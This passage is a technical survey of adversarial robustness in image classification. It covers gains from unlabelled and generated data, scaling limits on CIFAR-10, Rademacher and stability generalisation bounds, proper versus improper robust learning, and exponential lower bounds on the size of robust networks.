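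Irrelevant inputs make self-training less efficient. If half of the unlabelled inputs are noise that belongs to neither class, the learner needs twice as many relevant inputs, and so four times as many inputs in total.

Carmon and colleagues selected 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from. They labelled these images with a network trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, then used TRADES to train a second network on them and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 under the strongest attack tried on each network.

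| Training | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 only | 45.8% | 87.3% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 only | 55.4% | 84.9% |
| TRADES with 500,000 extra images | 62.5% | 89.7% |
| Ordinary training with the same extra images | 0% | 96.4% |

The last row shows that the extra images help robustness only with robust training. Rice and colleagues later found that the benefit also depends on early stopping.

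SVHN's 531,000 additional images come with correct labels, so Carmon and colleagues could test how much the labels matter. They removed these labels and had a network predict them. Adding the images with predicted labels raised accuracy under attack by 4 to 10 points over training on the 73,000 standard images alone, and restoring the correct labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10. With only 4,000 labelled images to start from, adding unlabelled images raised accuracy under attack by 21.7 points, more than 95% of the improvement from adding the same number of labelled ones.

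### When more data hurts

More training data can also make a robustly trained classifier less accurate on unperturbed inputs. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) proves that the difference in test performance between robust and ordinary training can grow with the number of samples. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that more data lowers the test error on unperturbed inputs when the attack used in training is weak, and raises it when the attack is strong. At medium strength, the error can fall, rise and then fall again as data is added (double descent).

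This can happen, for example, with a linear classifier whose weights lie between −1 and 1 and are chosen to maximise the average score on the training data under the worst attack. Coordinate j contributes w_j times its average in the training data (after multiplying each input by its label), minus μ|w_j|. The best weight is ±1 if that average exceeds μ in absolute value, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose all 3,072 coordinates have a true mean of 0.1 and noise of standard deviation 1, and the attack has radius 0.2. With 25 samples, the averages are so noisy that about 31% of them exceed 0.2 in magnitude with the right sign and 7% with the wrong sign. The resulting classifier correctly labels about 98.6% of unperturbed inputs. With 2,500 samples, the averages are close enough to 0.1 that almost certainly none exceeds 0.2, so every weight is zero and the classifier can only guess.

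In this example, the attacker can shift each coordinate by more than its mean, so robust classification is impossible with any amount of data. More data lets the learner detect this and stop using features that are useful without an attack. Schmidt and colleagues study attacks smaller than the typical difference between the classes, where more data does improve robust accuracy.

### Generated images and the limits of scale

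Collecting half a billion suitable photographs is hard, but image generators can produce as many as needed. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images and fitted formulas to the results. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is zero for a perfect match. At an FID of 1.65, the best of their generators, one of the fitted formulas for the test loss is approximately

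6.69/P^0.24 + 7.5/n^0.23 + 0.56,

where P is the number of parameters and n the number of training images. The last term is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images.

They used these formulas to help choose the sizes for larger training runs. Their best network had 366 million parameters and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, up from a previous record of about 71%. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was 93.68%. Training used 500 million samples from 300 million different generated images, with one real CIFAR-10 image mixed in for every seven generated ones. It took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Each step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step, mainly because of the ten-step attack.

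A smaller network of 79 million parameters reached 71.59% with about as much training computation as the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters. Earlier work had used networks that were too large for the amount of data. Another network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%, so the final training did not need real images.

For the best network, the terms for parameters and data are about 0.06 and 0.08, far smaller than the constant 0.56. Because the exponent is only 0.23, ten times as many images would reduce the data term by 41% and raise accuracy by only about 2.3 points. With unlimited images of the same quality and unlimited parameters, accuracy would level off at about 84%. Perfect image quality would raise this limit to about 90%. These limits are extrapolated far beyond the measured range, and they concern one family of networks and one training method. Bartoldson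 and colleagues estimate that even with unlimited real CIFAR-10 data, coming close to the 90% limit would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time.

Part of the remaining error may come from the benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. Using these answers and GPT-4's, the team judged 727 images invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or made it look like a different one. Without these images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

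The study is small, and the participants were not independent. The attack also targeted the network, so the human figure does not measure how well people would withstand an attack designed for them. Still, the study qualifies Yang and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10 classes are well separated at this radius, because a ball that contains no CIFAR-10 image from another class can still contain an input that people would assign to another class.

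## Why a perfect robust fit may fail on new data

More training images narrow the gap between training and test accuracy under attack, but knowing this isn't enough to judge how well a particular network that fits every training ball will do on new data. An adversarial generalisation bound gives an upper limit on a classifier's robust test error, based on its robust training error and the capacity of the class it comes from.

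### What robust memorisation does to a uniform bound

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, start from a standard bound of this kind. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of N training examples, every classifier f in a class F satisfies

robust test error ≤ robust training error + 2R + 3·√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

Here R is the Rademacher complexity of the adversarial 0-1 loss. Let ℓ_f(i) be 1 if the ball around x_i contains an input that f misclassifies, and 0 otherwise. Then

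R = E_σ [ max over f in F of (1/N) Σ σ_i ℓ_f(i) ],

where the σ_i are independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2.

R measures how closely the failures of a classifier in F can match random signs. If F contains a single classifier, its losses don't depend on the signs and R is zero. Robust test error can then exceed robust training error by at most the last term, which is 0.022 for N = 50,000 and δ = 1%. In a larger class, the f that best matches the signs depends on what they are, and R grows.

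Suppose F can robustly fit every labelling of the N training points. Then for any given signs, some f in F robustly fits the labelling that changes the label of every point with σ_i = +1 and keeps the rest. Measured against the original labels, this f fails in every ball with σ_i = +1 and in no ball with σ_i = −1, so the average in the formula equals the share of positive signs. The expected value of this share is 1/2, which is the maximum for any class because the losses lie between 0 and 1. For a perfect robust fit, the bound is therefore 0 + 1 + 0.022 = 1.022, which is vacuous because an error rate never exceeds 1.

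The argument needs all training points to be more than 2μ apart, including those with the same label. In Yang and colleagues' random labelling of CIFAR-10, the closest images with different labels were 0.125 apart, which is more than 2μ = 0.063. One pair in ten shares a random label, and a few of these pairs may be closer, but they matter little because R is still at least m/(2N) if F can robustly fit every labelling of only m of the N points. The running-maximum networks of Yu, Gao and Zhang form such a class. The Wide ResNet that Dong and colleagues trained may belong to another, since it fitted random labels almost perfectly under attack.

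When a bound is vacuous, a network with a perfect robust fit may succeed or fail on new data. Suppose new images are drawn at random from a pool of 100,000 separated images, of which 50,000 are in the training set. A class that can robustly fit every labelling of the pool contains a network that classifies every ball correctly. It also contains one that is right in the training balls and wrong in all the others. Both have zero robust training error, but the second has a robust test error of 50%.

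Since the bound covers every function in the class, a single function with a large robust generalisation gap implies that the complexity is large. More and colleagues use this argument for squared error and noisy labels, but it also works for the 0-1 loss. Dong and colleagues' TRADES network, trained without regularisers on CIFAR-10 with true labels, had a gap of 62.2 points. Unless its training set was among the 1% or fewer for which the bound fails, R is at least (0.622 − 0.022)/2 = 0.30 for any class that contains this network and doesn't depend on the training data. The high complexity is therefore not just a weakness of the theory, because training can find networks with a gap this large.

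On some distributions, no learner can achieve low robust error with N samples. Suppose the inputs are N separated points, all equally likely, each labelled by a fair coin flip. After N draws, a learner has missed about 37% of the points. It can only guess their labels, so its expected robust error is at least 18%. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove more generally that if a class can robustly fit every labelling of m points, learning it to robust error β on every distribution takes at least on the order of m/β samples.

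This number m does not determine whether a class is learnable. Montasser and colleagues construct a class that cannot robustly fit both labels on even one ball, yet no number of samples is enough to learn it. A class with infinite VC dimension can also be learnable. For example, if an attacker may replace an input with any other input, only the two constant classifiers can be robust, and one sample is enough to choose between them.

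### A class on which every proper learner fails

In ordinary learning, if a class has a finite VC dimension, then with enough samples every classifier in the class that fits the training data has a low test error. Montasser and colleagues prove that this is no longer true under attack for proper learners, even when the VC dimension is 1. A proper learner must return a classifier from the class it is trying to learn. Robust empirical risk minimisation, which returns the classifier with the lowest robust training error, is proper, and adversarial training approximates it.

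A small example shows how the proof works. Take the points 0, 10 and 20 on a line, all labelled +, and the ball of radius 1 around each. The class has three classifiers, each of which outputs + everywhere except at one input: 0.5 for h₁, 10.5 for h₂ and 20.5 for h₃. Its VC dimension is 1, because no classifier outputs − at two inputs. All three classifiers label the three points correctly, but each makes an error in one of the balls.

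New inputs come from only two of the three points, with equal probability, and the learner doesn't know which two. Whichever two they are, some classifier has a robust error of zero, because its one mistake lies in the ball of the missing point. Suppose the learner sees one example, the point 0. Both h₂ and h₃ fit its ball perfectly, but one has a robust test error of 0 and the other of 1/2. The learner can't tell which is which from this example, so the expected error is 1/4.

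The general construction has 3m points, and inputs are drawn from 2m of them. Each classifier fails in exactly m balls, at inputs where all the other classifiers output +, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. For every proper learner with m samples, some choice of the 2m points gives an expected robust error of at least 1/4, and the error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. For m = 50,000, even a learner that fits all its training balls has an expected robust error of about 27%, although its ordinary error is zero.

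A larger sample would be enough in this example. To rule out every sample size with a single class, Montasser and colleagues combine such classes for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each on its own set of points. They also make every classifier output − at all the points of the other sets, so that it is useless there. The combined class still has VC dimension 1, but no number of samples is enough for a proper learner.

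These classifiers fail at isolated inputs. A continuous network would fail on a small region, as the networks of Kim and colleagues do when a ball crosses a ramp. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether proper learning fails for any class of networks used in practice. It does not fail for linear classifiers, because an attack doesn't raise their VC dimension, as Daniel Cullina and colleagues showed in 2018.

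### A majority vote that succeeds

In the three-point example, the correct output is + everywhere. None of the three classifiers in the class does this, but their majority vote does, because at most one of them outputs − at any input. An improper learner may return this vote even though it is outside the class. Montasser and colleagues prove that for every class of finite VC dimension v, and every attack, some improper learner reaches a low robust error whenever a classifier in the class has zero robust error.

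Their learner works in four steps:

- For every group of about v training examples, it finds a classifier in the class that is right on all the balls in the group.
- It replaces the training balls by a finite set of inputs. If all the classifiers from the previous step treat two inputs alike, it keeps only one of them.
- It runs a boosting algorithm on these inputs. In each round it chooses a classifier with a weighted error below 1/3, then raises the weights of the inputs that this classifier gets wrong. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are right at every input.
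- It selects a small number of the chosen classifiers that still have a correct majority at every input.

A suitable classifier exists in every round because fitting about v inputs, drawn according to the weights, is enough for an error below 1/3. Each of these inputs lies in a training ball, and the learner has already found a classifier that is correct on all of those balls.

The final vote also has zero robust training error, like the proper learner's choice in the example. The difference is that it depends on only k training examples, and the other N − k serve as a test set. For a fixed choice of the k examples, a vote with a robust error above β is right on all the other balls with probability below (1 − β)^(N−k). There are at most N^k choices, so with probability at least 1 − δ

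robust test error ≤ (k·ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (N − k).

If 100 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images determine the vote, the bound is 2.2% at δ = 1%. The running-maximum network depends on every training image, so k equals N and this argument gives no guarantee.

For the majority vote, k is of order v·v*, where v* is the dual VC dimension. To define it, swap the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers in the class for which every pattern of answers occurs at some input. The dual VC dimension matters twice in the proof, because it limits both the number of inputs that the learner has to keep and the number of voters. The number of samples needed for a robust error of β is at most of order

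(v·v*/β)·log(v·v*/β) + (1/β)·log(1/δ).

When no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, a similar bound holds for the excess error over the best classifier in the class, with β² in place of β.

The dual VC dimension v* is always below 2^(v+1), so the bound can be exponential in v. For linear classifiers, v* is only of order d, and v·v* is about 9.4 million at CIFAR-10's input dimension. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether a better learner or analysis could replace the exponential dependence on v with a linear one.

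If the attacker has only k′ options per input, log k′ can replace v*, up to smaller factors. On images with 256 levels per colour value, an attack of radius 8/255 has at most 17 options per value. An image with 3,072 colour values then has at most 17^3,072 options, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 8,700. An earlier bound by Idan Attias and colleagues, which also covers proper learners, grows with k′·log k′ and is too large to be useful here.

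The improper learner is also impractical. It calls a robust training routine about N^v times, and a class that can memorise 50,000 arbitrary points has a v of at least 50,000. Even if v* were 1, the bound would require more samples than CIFAR-10 has. Montasser and colleagues take the result as a reason to try ensembles, which combine several trained models.

### Where the input dimension enters

A class can have a small Rademacher complexity despite having many parameters if its weights are small. Consider linear classifiers w · x with ‖w‖_p ≤ B, where ‖w‖_p is the ℓp norm of the weights. As in the Gaussian model, an ℓ∞ attack of radius μ can lower every score by μ times the sum of the absolute weights, which can be as large as B·d^(1−1/p) under the constraint. The average of N random signs is typically about 1/√N in size, so the attack adds a term of order

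μ·B·d^(1−1/p) / √N

to the complexity of the scores. Yin and colleagues prove that a term of this order is unavoidable. With an ℓ2 constraint it grows with √d, and with an ℓ1 constraint the dimension drops out.

*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) extends this to attacks in any ℓr norm. The dimension factor becomes max(d^(1−1/r−1/p), 1), and the upper and lower bounds again match up to constants. The factor equals 1 for every d exactly when 1/r + 1/p is at least 1. The table gives the factor for d = 3,072.

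| Attack | ℓ1 bound on weights | ℓ2 bound on weights | ℓ∞ bound on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 55 | 3,072 |

Despite the factor of 55 for ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ2 weights, an attack may add little to the complexity. Without an attack, the complexity is proportional to the ℓ2 length of the inputs, which also grows with √d if the colour values keep their size. If a typical colour value is 0.5, an attack of radius 8/255 adds less than a tenth to this complexity. Dimension matters more when the ℓ2 length of the inputs and the attack radius per coordinate stay fixed as d grows. Like the Gaussian sample bound of Schmidt and colleagues, the result shows that dimension can make robust learning harder, but it doesn't explain the size of the gap on CIFAR-10.

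In experiments with linear classifiers on MNIST, Yin and colleagues found that an ℓ1 penalty on the weights reduced the robust generalisation gap, and that the gap grew with the input dimension. The penalty is less helpful in deep networks, where Rice and colleagues found that it did worse than early stopping.

For deep networks, Yin and colleagues bound the product of the layers' spectral norms by r. The complexity of the scores under attack is then at least

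c·r·(‖X‖_F/N + μ·√(d/N)),

where c is a constant and ‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared input values in the training set. The second term again contains √d, whereas Peter Bartlett and colleagues had obtained an upper bound for ordinary training that depends on the dimension only through a logarithm and the size of the inputs.

Norm bounds don't help with the robust memorisers of the earlier sections, because those networks are too steep. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius, the running-maximum network can have an ℓ2 slope of 67·√3,072 ≈ 3,700, and r must be at least as large as the slope. With colour values of about 0.5, the lower bound is about 490·c. Neighbouring labels are only 1 apart, so a bound based on r gives no useful guarantee unless c is tiny.

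An upper bound for networks is harder to prove, because there is no simple formula for the worst input in a ball. For one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues replace the adversarial loss with a surrogate that is at least as large and can be computed in polynomial time. The term that the attack adds to the bound then does not depend on the input dimension d, provided that the sum of the absolute first-layer weights is bounded. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) argues that such a result cannot bound the robust generalisation gap. The result still gives a valid upper bound on robust test error, but this is useful only if the surrogate loss on the training set is low, and a network with a perfect robust fit may have a high surrogate loss. Awasthi and colleagues avoid the surrogate and bound the complexity of one-hidden-layer networks directly, although their general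 bound depends on the input dimension.

Smooth functions behave differently from linear ones with bounded weights. More and colleagues show that for the class of all functions with values between −1 and 1 and Lipschitz constant L, the complexity of the robust squared loss is at most eight times the ordinary complexity of the class, whatever the attack radius. Taking the highest or lowest value of such a function within a ball around each point gives another function with Lipschitz constant L, so an attack adds no new kind of function to the class. However, the ordinary complexity of this class is already very high in 3,072 dimensions, so the result does not give a useful bound for images.

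### Bounds that follow the training procedure

The bounds so far cover every classifier in a class, including bad memorisers that training might never produce, whereas stability bounds cover only the classifier that training returns. A training procedure is uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the expected loss at any input by at most a small amount. The expected generalisation gap is then at most that amount.

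Suppose we run stochastic gradient descent for T steps of size α on two training sets that differ in one example, and track the distance between the two sets of weights. Let L be the largest rate at which the loss changes with the weights, and assume the loss is convex in the weights.

Without an attack, and with a smooth loss and small steps, a step on a shared example never increases the distance. A step on the differing example increases it by at most 2αL, and about one step in N uses that example. After T steps the distance is at most 2αLT/N on average, so the gap is at most 2αL²T/N, which shrinks as N grows.

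Under attack, the loss is less smooth. As in Dong and colleagues' bound, the gradient can jump by up to 2μK, where K limits how fast it changes with the input. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, show that each step on a shared example can then increase the distance by 2αμK. The bound on the gap in robust loss becomes

αLT·(2μK + 2L/N).

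The first term does not shrink as N grows. For μ = 8/255, N = 50,000 and K = L = 1, it is about 1,600 times as large as the second.

In 2021, Yue Xing, Qifan Song and Guang Cheng used a different bound, which holds for any convex loss, smooth or not. According to Xiao and colleagues, it limits the distance between the weights to order αL(√T + T/N), so the gap is at most of order αL²(√T + T/N). Xiao and colleagues criticise this bound because it doesn't depend on the attack radius. The bound is the same for a radius near zero, where robust generalisation is easy, and for a radius of 16/255, where robust generalisation is poor.

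With T = N² steps of size N^(−3/2), however, both terms of the older bound are of order 1/√N, and so is the usual bound on the error from incomplete optimisation. For convex losses, slow enough training therefore closes the gap as N grows, even under attack. Xiao and colleagues' upper bound has a term that doesn't vanish, but this doesn't limit what training can achieve. For CIFAR-10, N² steps on single images would be 50,000 epochs, far more than are used in practice.

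Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the distance between the weights. They conclude that robust test accuracy falls as the radius grows, at a rate between μ√T and μT when T is large. They report that results on four image datasets were consistent with this. In their bound, a weak attack during training increases the gap further, and early stopping reduces it by limiting the total length of the steps.

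The bound fits the timing of robust overfitting less well. Robust overfitting begins after the first cut in the learning rate, but in Rice and colleagues' runs, about 95% of the sum of the step sizes, and so of the bound, came before that cut.

The losses of deep networks are not convex in the weights, and the version of the bound that Zhang and colleagues state for the cross-entropy loss doesn't assume that they are. Its extra term stays positive even at radius zero, where adversarial training is the same as ordinary training. A bound of this form therefore allows a gap for both kinds of training and cannot explain why adversarial training generalises worse.

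### When ordinary memorising networks generalise

The same questions arise without an attack, where the theory relates memorisation to sample size more directly. *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies two-class distributions in which inputs of different classes are at least some ℓ2 distance c apart. It shows that without this assumption, there is a distribution on which no network does better than chance.

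A network of width 6 and depth of order √N, up to logarithmic factors, can memorise N samples from such a distribution. The construction resembles that of Vardi and colleagues, but only points with different labels need to be separated. For large N, an even smaller network is enough, because a network that classifies the whole distribution correctly also memorises every sample drawn from it, and its size doesn't depend on N. Yu and colleagues therefore define the memorisation parameter complexity N_D of a distribution, a number of parameters sufficient to memorise almost any sample from it, however large.

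For almost every distribution, some network with about √N parameters memorises its training set but generalises poorly. For any width w, there is also a distribution in more than w dimensions on which every memoriser of width w fails to generalise. This includes the fixed-width networks that reach the optimal parameter count.

The number of samples needed for good test accuracy is of order N_D², up to logarithms:

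- For memorisers in general, at least about N_D²/ln² N_D samples are necessary.
- For memorisers with at most N_D parameters, about N_D²·ln N_D samples are enough.

The square matches the upper bound on the VC dimension of networks with P parameters, which is of order P². Ignoring constants and logarithms, CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are enough only if N_D is at most about 224, which is fewer than one parameter per colour value in an image. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why ordinary networks generalise on CIFAR-10.

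For some distributions, the number of samples needed is exponential in the dimension. No polynomial-time algorithm can find the memorisers with at most N_D parameters unless P = NP. A polynomial-time algorithm can build a memoriser that generalises, but it may need a larger sample, and the memoriser has on the order of N²d parameters. For CIFAR-10, that is about 7.7 × 10¹², almost three times as many as the running-maximum network has, counting zeros.

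Several of these results have robust counterparts. Kim and colleagues' network uses about √N parameters, plus an input layer, but only at very small radii. Width is a stricter limit when the fit must be robust, because a network that is too narrow may not even fit the balls around its training points. Finding a robust fit is NP-hard for networks with two hidden neurons. Li and colleagues' exponential bound on network size parallels the exponential number of samples.

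The idea behind N_D also works for robust memorisation. If the attack radius μ is below c/2, the difference between an input's distances to the two classes has the right sign throughout every ball, and its size is at least c − 2μ. A ReLU network can approximate this difference closely enough to keep the sign right, so a network of fixed size robustly memorises every sample from the distribution.

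Networks of that fixed size have a finite VC dimension, so Montasser and colleagues' majority vote can learn robustly from a finite number of samples. Their theorem covers only the vote, and a single network of that size that fits all the training balls may still fail on new ones. This guarantee is weaker than the one for ordinary memorisation, where every memoriser with at most N_D parameters generalises once the sample is large enough.

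## Robust test accuracy can need exponentially larger networks

For any distribution with separated classes, some ReLU network correctly classifies the ball around every possible input. But Li and colleagues prove that on some of these distributions, a network needs exponentially many parameters in the input dimension d to achieve low robust test error, whereas about Nd parameters are enough for zero robust training error on N examples. Preetum Nakkiran showed in 2019 that a robust classifier can be exponentially more complex than an ordinary one, but his result did not account for separation between the classes. In Li and colleagues' example, the classes are well separated and a hyperplane divides them.

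### Separation alone is not enough

Let 2ε be the full distance between two classes A and B in the cube [0, 1]^d, and let ρε be the robustness radius. Li and colleagues start from the function

f*(x) = (dist(x, B) − dist(x, A)) / (dist(x, A) + dist(x, B)).

Like the plain difference between the two distances, f* has the right sign in every ball, and its absolute value there is at least 1 − ρ. A network that approximates f* with an error below 1 − ρ therefore classifies every ball correctly. A standard approximation method achieves this error with about ((1 − ρ)ε)^(−d) parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

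Without further assumptions, ordinary accuracy also requires exponentially many parameters. The cube contains at least (2ε)^(−d) grid points that are 2ε apart in ℓ∞ distance, and every labelling of these points gives two separated classes. Networks that can fit every labelling, and so shatter the grid, need on the order of (2ε)^(−d/2) parameters, up to smaller factors. Networks of moderate size classify photographs well, so photographs must have some structure besides separation. Li and colleagues therefore also assume that a linear classifier can tell the classes apart.

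### A grid beside a hyperplane

Let K be 1/(2ε), rounded down. In the ℓ∞ version of the construction, each of the first d − 1 coordinates takes one of the values 1/K, 2/K, …, 1, which gives n = K^(d−1) grid positions. An arbitrary function φ assigns +1 or −1 to each position. The dataset has one point per position, with last coordinate 1/2 + h if the label is +1 and 1/2 − h if it is −1. The offset h is smaller than the robustness radius ρε.

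For d = 2 and 2ε = 0.1, this gives ten points at horizontal positions 0.1, 0.2, …, 1, each slightly above or below the line at height 1/2. Neighbouring points are at least 0.1 apart, whatever their labels. In general, any two points differ by at least 1/K ≥ 2ε in one of the first d − 1 coordinates. The classes are therefore well separated, although every point is very close to the hyperplane between them.

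Without an attack, a linear classifier that checks whether the last coordinate is above or below 1/2 makes no errors, and a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a hyperplane with test error β from about d/β² samples. Under attack, the last-coordinate classifier fails on every point, because a shift of slightly more than h in that coordinate moves the point across the hyperplane.

A robust classifier must determine the label from the first d − 1 coordinates. The ball around each data point contains the point's projection onto the hyperplane where the last coordinate is 1/2, so the classifier must give the projection the same label as the data point. Changing φ changes the labels of the n projected points but not their positions. If networks with at most P parameters can reach zero robust test error for every φ, they shatter these n points, so their VC dimension is at least n.

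Different labellings might call for different architectures. To deal with this, Li and colleagues embed all networks with at most P parameters in one large network with about P layers of P neurons, which has about P³ parameters. Its VC dimension is at most of order P⁶, so P must be at least of order

n^(1/6) ≈ (2ε)^(−(d−1)/6).

Using the bound of Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues would raise the exponent from (d − 1)/6 to about (d − 1)/4. Their bound takes depth into account and limits the VC dimension of the large network to order P⁴ log P.

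### Allowing some errors

The theorem also rules out small networks that fail in up to 10% of the balls. Such networks don't have to shatter all n projected points, so the proof counts the labellings they can produce on half of them. With n = 10 points and at most one error, the count goes as follows:

- There are 1,024 labellings of the ten points. For each one, some network is right on at least nine points, and so on at least 126 sets of five points.
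- Five points with fixed labels occur in 32 of the 1,024 labellings. The networks therefore produce at least 1,024 × 126 / 32 = 4,032 different labelled sets of five.
- Ten points contain only 252 sets of five. At least one of these sets must therefore receive 4,032 / 252 = 16 or more of its 32 possible labellings.

For general n, some set of V = n/2 points receives at least 1.6^V labellings. By a classical lemma, a class of VC dimension v can produce at most (eV/v)^v labellings of V points. For v = V/10 this is about 1.39^V, which is too few, so v must be larger than V/10 = n/20. Tolerating errors in 10% of the balls therefore lowers the bound on the VC dimension by only a factor of 20.

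This count assumes that all grid points are equally likely. If each point has at least a fraction μ₀ of its uniform probability, there is still some labelling φ for which every small network has robust test error at least 0.1·μ₀. A random φ is almost certainly hard, because a class of small VC dimension produces few labellings of the grid, and each of them is within 10% of only a small share of all possible φ.

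The same proof works for any type of model whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters, including sigmoid networks. Bubeck and Sellke's network with a single adjustable parameter shows that some such condition is necessary.

### The bound in numbers

The table gives the orders of magnitude for 2ε = 0.1 and N = 50,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Task | Parameters, d = 31 | Parameters, d = 3,072 |
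|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy on the grid (linear classifier) | 32 | 3,073 |
| Robust fit to the training points (sufficient) | 1.6 × 10⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| Robust test error below 10% (necessary) | 10⁵ | 7 × 10^511 |

At d = 31, the exponent is 30/6 = 5, and the lower bound of 100,000 parameters is smaller than the number sufficient to fit the training set. At d = 53, the bound passes 366 million, the size of Bartoldson and colleagues' most robust CIFAR-10 network. At d = 3,072, no physical network could be large enough. Replacing 0.1 with CIFAR-10's measured ℓ∞ separation of 0.212 still gives a lower bound of about 10^345 parameters.

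These figures would apply to photographs only if photographs were spread over the whole grid and had an unfavourable labelling. For 2ε = 0.1, the grid in 3,072 dimensions has 10^3,071 positions.

### Data on a manifold

Photographs probably fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Li and colleagues therefore also study data on a manifold, a curved k-dimensional surface inside the cube, with k much smaller than d. They cite work that compressed 784-pixel MNIST images to about ten numbers each.

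On such data, a network of order

(√d / ((1 − ρ)ε))^(k′), with k′ of order k·log d,

can reach zero robust test error, up to logarithmic factors. The proof covers the manifold with small patches and projects each patch to k′ dimensions while almost preserving distances. It then approximates f* on every patch and blends the results. The manifold must be compact and must not bend too sharply, and a small network must be able to compute the blending weights.

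For MNIST, with k = 10, radius 0.1 and the measured separation of 0.737, the formula gives about 10^134 parameters if k′ = k·ln d, while the bound for the full cube gives about 10^448. Both numbers leave out constants, and neither is useful for choosing a network. The guarantee also covers only perturbed inputs that stay on the manifold, but an attacker who changes pixel values can produce inputs outside it.

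The lower bound is exponential in k as well. It holds for complete and compact manifolds with non-negative Ricci curvature, a condition that limits how fast volume grows with distance. On any such manifold, there are two separated classes for which low robust test error takes at least on the order of

(2ε√(d/k))^(−k/2)

parameters. The proof places as many points as possible on the manifold at distance 2ε from each other and counts labellings, much as on the grid. However, it counts the labels at the points themselves, so the same bound holds for ordinary test error. It doesn't show that robustness costs more than accuracy on a manifold.

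The formula is also weak at realistic values. It exceeds one parameter only if k is larger than (2ε)²d, which is about 138 for CIFAR-10's separation and dimension. By comparison, Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's intrinsic dimension.

### Expressive power or training

Li and colleagues conjecture that robust test accuracy is low in practice because networks of practical size cannot express a robust classifier, so better training algorithms would not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues had argued the opposite two years earlier, inferring from the measured separations that a smooth and robust classifier exists and blaming current training methods for not finding it.

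Part of their evidence comes from adding dropout to robust training. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the test accuracy of a TRADES network under PGD attack from 48.6% to 52.3% and reduced the gap between training and test accuracy under attack from 42.7 to 26.5 points. On SVHN, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 63.2% and the gap shrank from 23.9 to 6.0 points. With plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, dropout narrowed the gap but did not raise test accuracy. Dropout doesn't enlarge a network, so the TRADES networks trained without it had not reached the best robustness possible at their size.

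Li and colleagues reply that a robust function can exist even when no network of moderate size can compute it. On the grid, f* has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/ε, yet for most labellings a network needs exponentially many parameters to approximate it well enough. The near-perfect robust network that Yang and colleagues trained with access to the CIFAR-10 test images doesn't refute this, because it only had to fit 60,000 known images. About Nd parameters are enough for that. Yang and colleagues note that measurements on finite datasets do not imply perfect robustness on the whole distribution.

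The reply shows that the argument from separation is incomplete, but it doesn't establish the conjecture. On the grid, the label at one position doesn't help predict the label at the next, whereas the classes of photographs follow regular patterns of shape and texture. People also classify photographs accurately, and small perturbations rarely change their answers. Prach and Lampert (*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, 2024) take this as proof that accurate and robust classifiers exist for such tasks, but human performance doesn't show how large an artificial network would have to be.

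### Accurate on new images but not robust

A theory of robust overfitting also has to explain why adversarially trained networks usually classify unperturbed test images well. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) shows that a network can combine low ordinary test error, zero robust training error and high robust test error without being much larger. Binghui Li co-wrote both this paper and the one that proves the exponential lower bound.

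Li and Li start from a network of polynomial size that classifies unperturbed inputs correctly but is not robust. Inside the ball around each training point, they replace its output with the training label, which takes about Nd additional parameters. They leave the output unchanged elsewhere, so the network remains accurate but easy to attack on new inputs, which usually lie outside these balls. They also extend the exponential lower bound to distributions on which an accurate network of polynomial size exists. They suggest that adversarial training may produce this smaller network because a robust classifier would be too large.

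Measurements on trained networks are consistent with this account. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss was flat within the training radius around training images and steep beyond it. During training on CIFAR-10, the loss around test images became steeper even within that radius.

Li and Li also varied network size. They trained 34-layer Wide ResNets at four widths on CIFAR-10, and accuracy under attack on the training images rose from 64.2% for the narrowest to 99.6% for the widest, which was ten times as wide. On MNIST, small convolutional networks were accurate after ordinary training, but after adversarial training at radius 0.3 they predicted the same class for every image. As the networks grew, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack stayed large at first, then gradually decreased for the largest ones. Size clearly matters for fitting the training set robustly, but results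 from networks in this range can't test a claim about exponential size.

### A case where training fails although a tiny robust network exists

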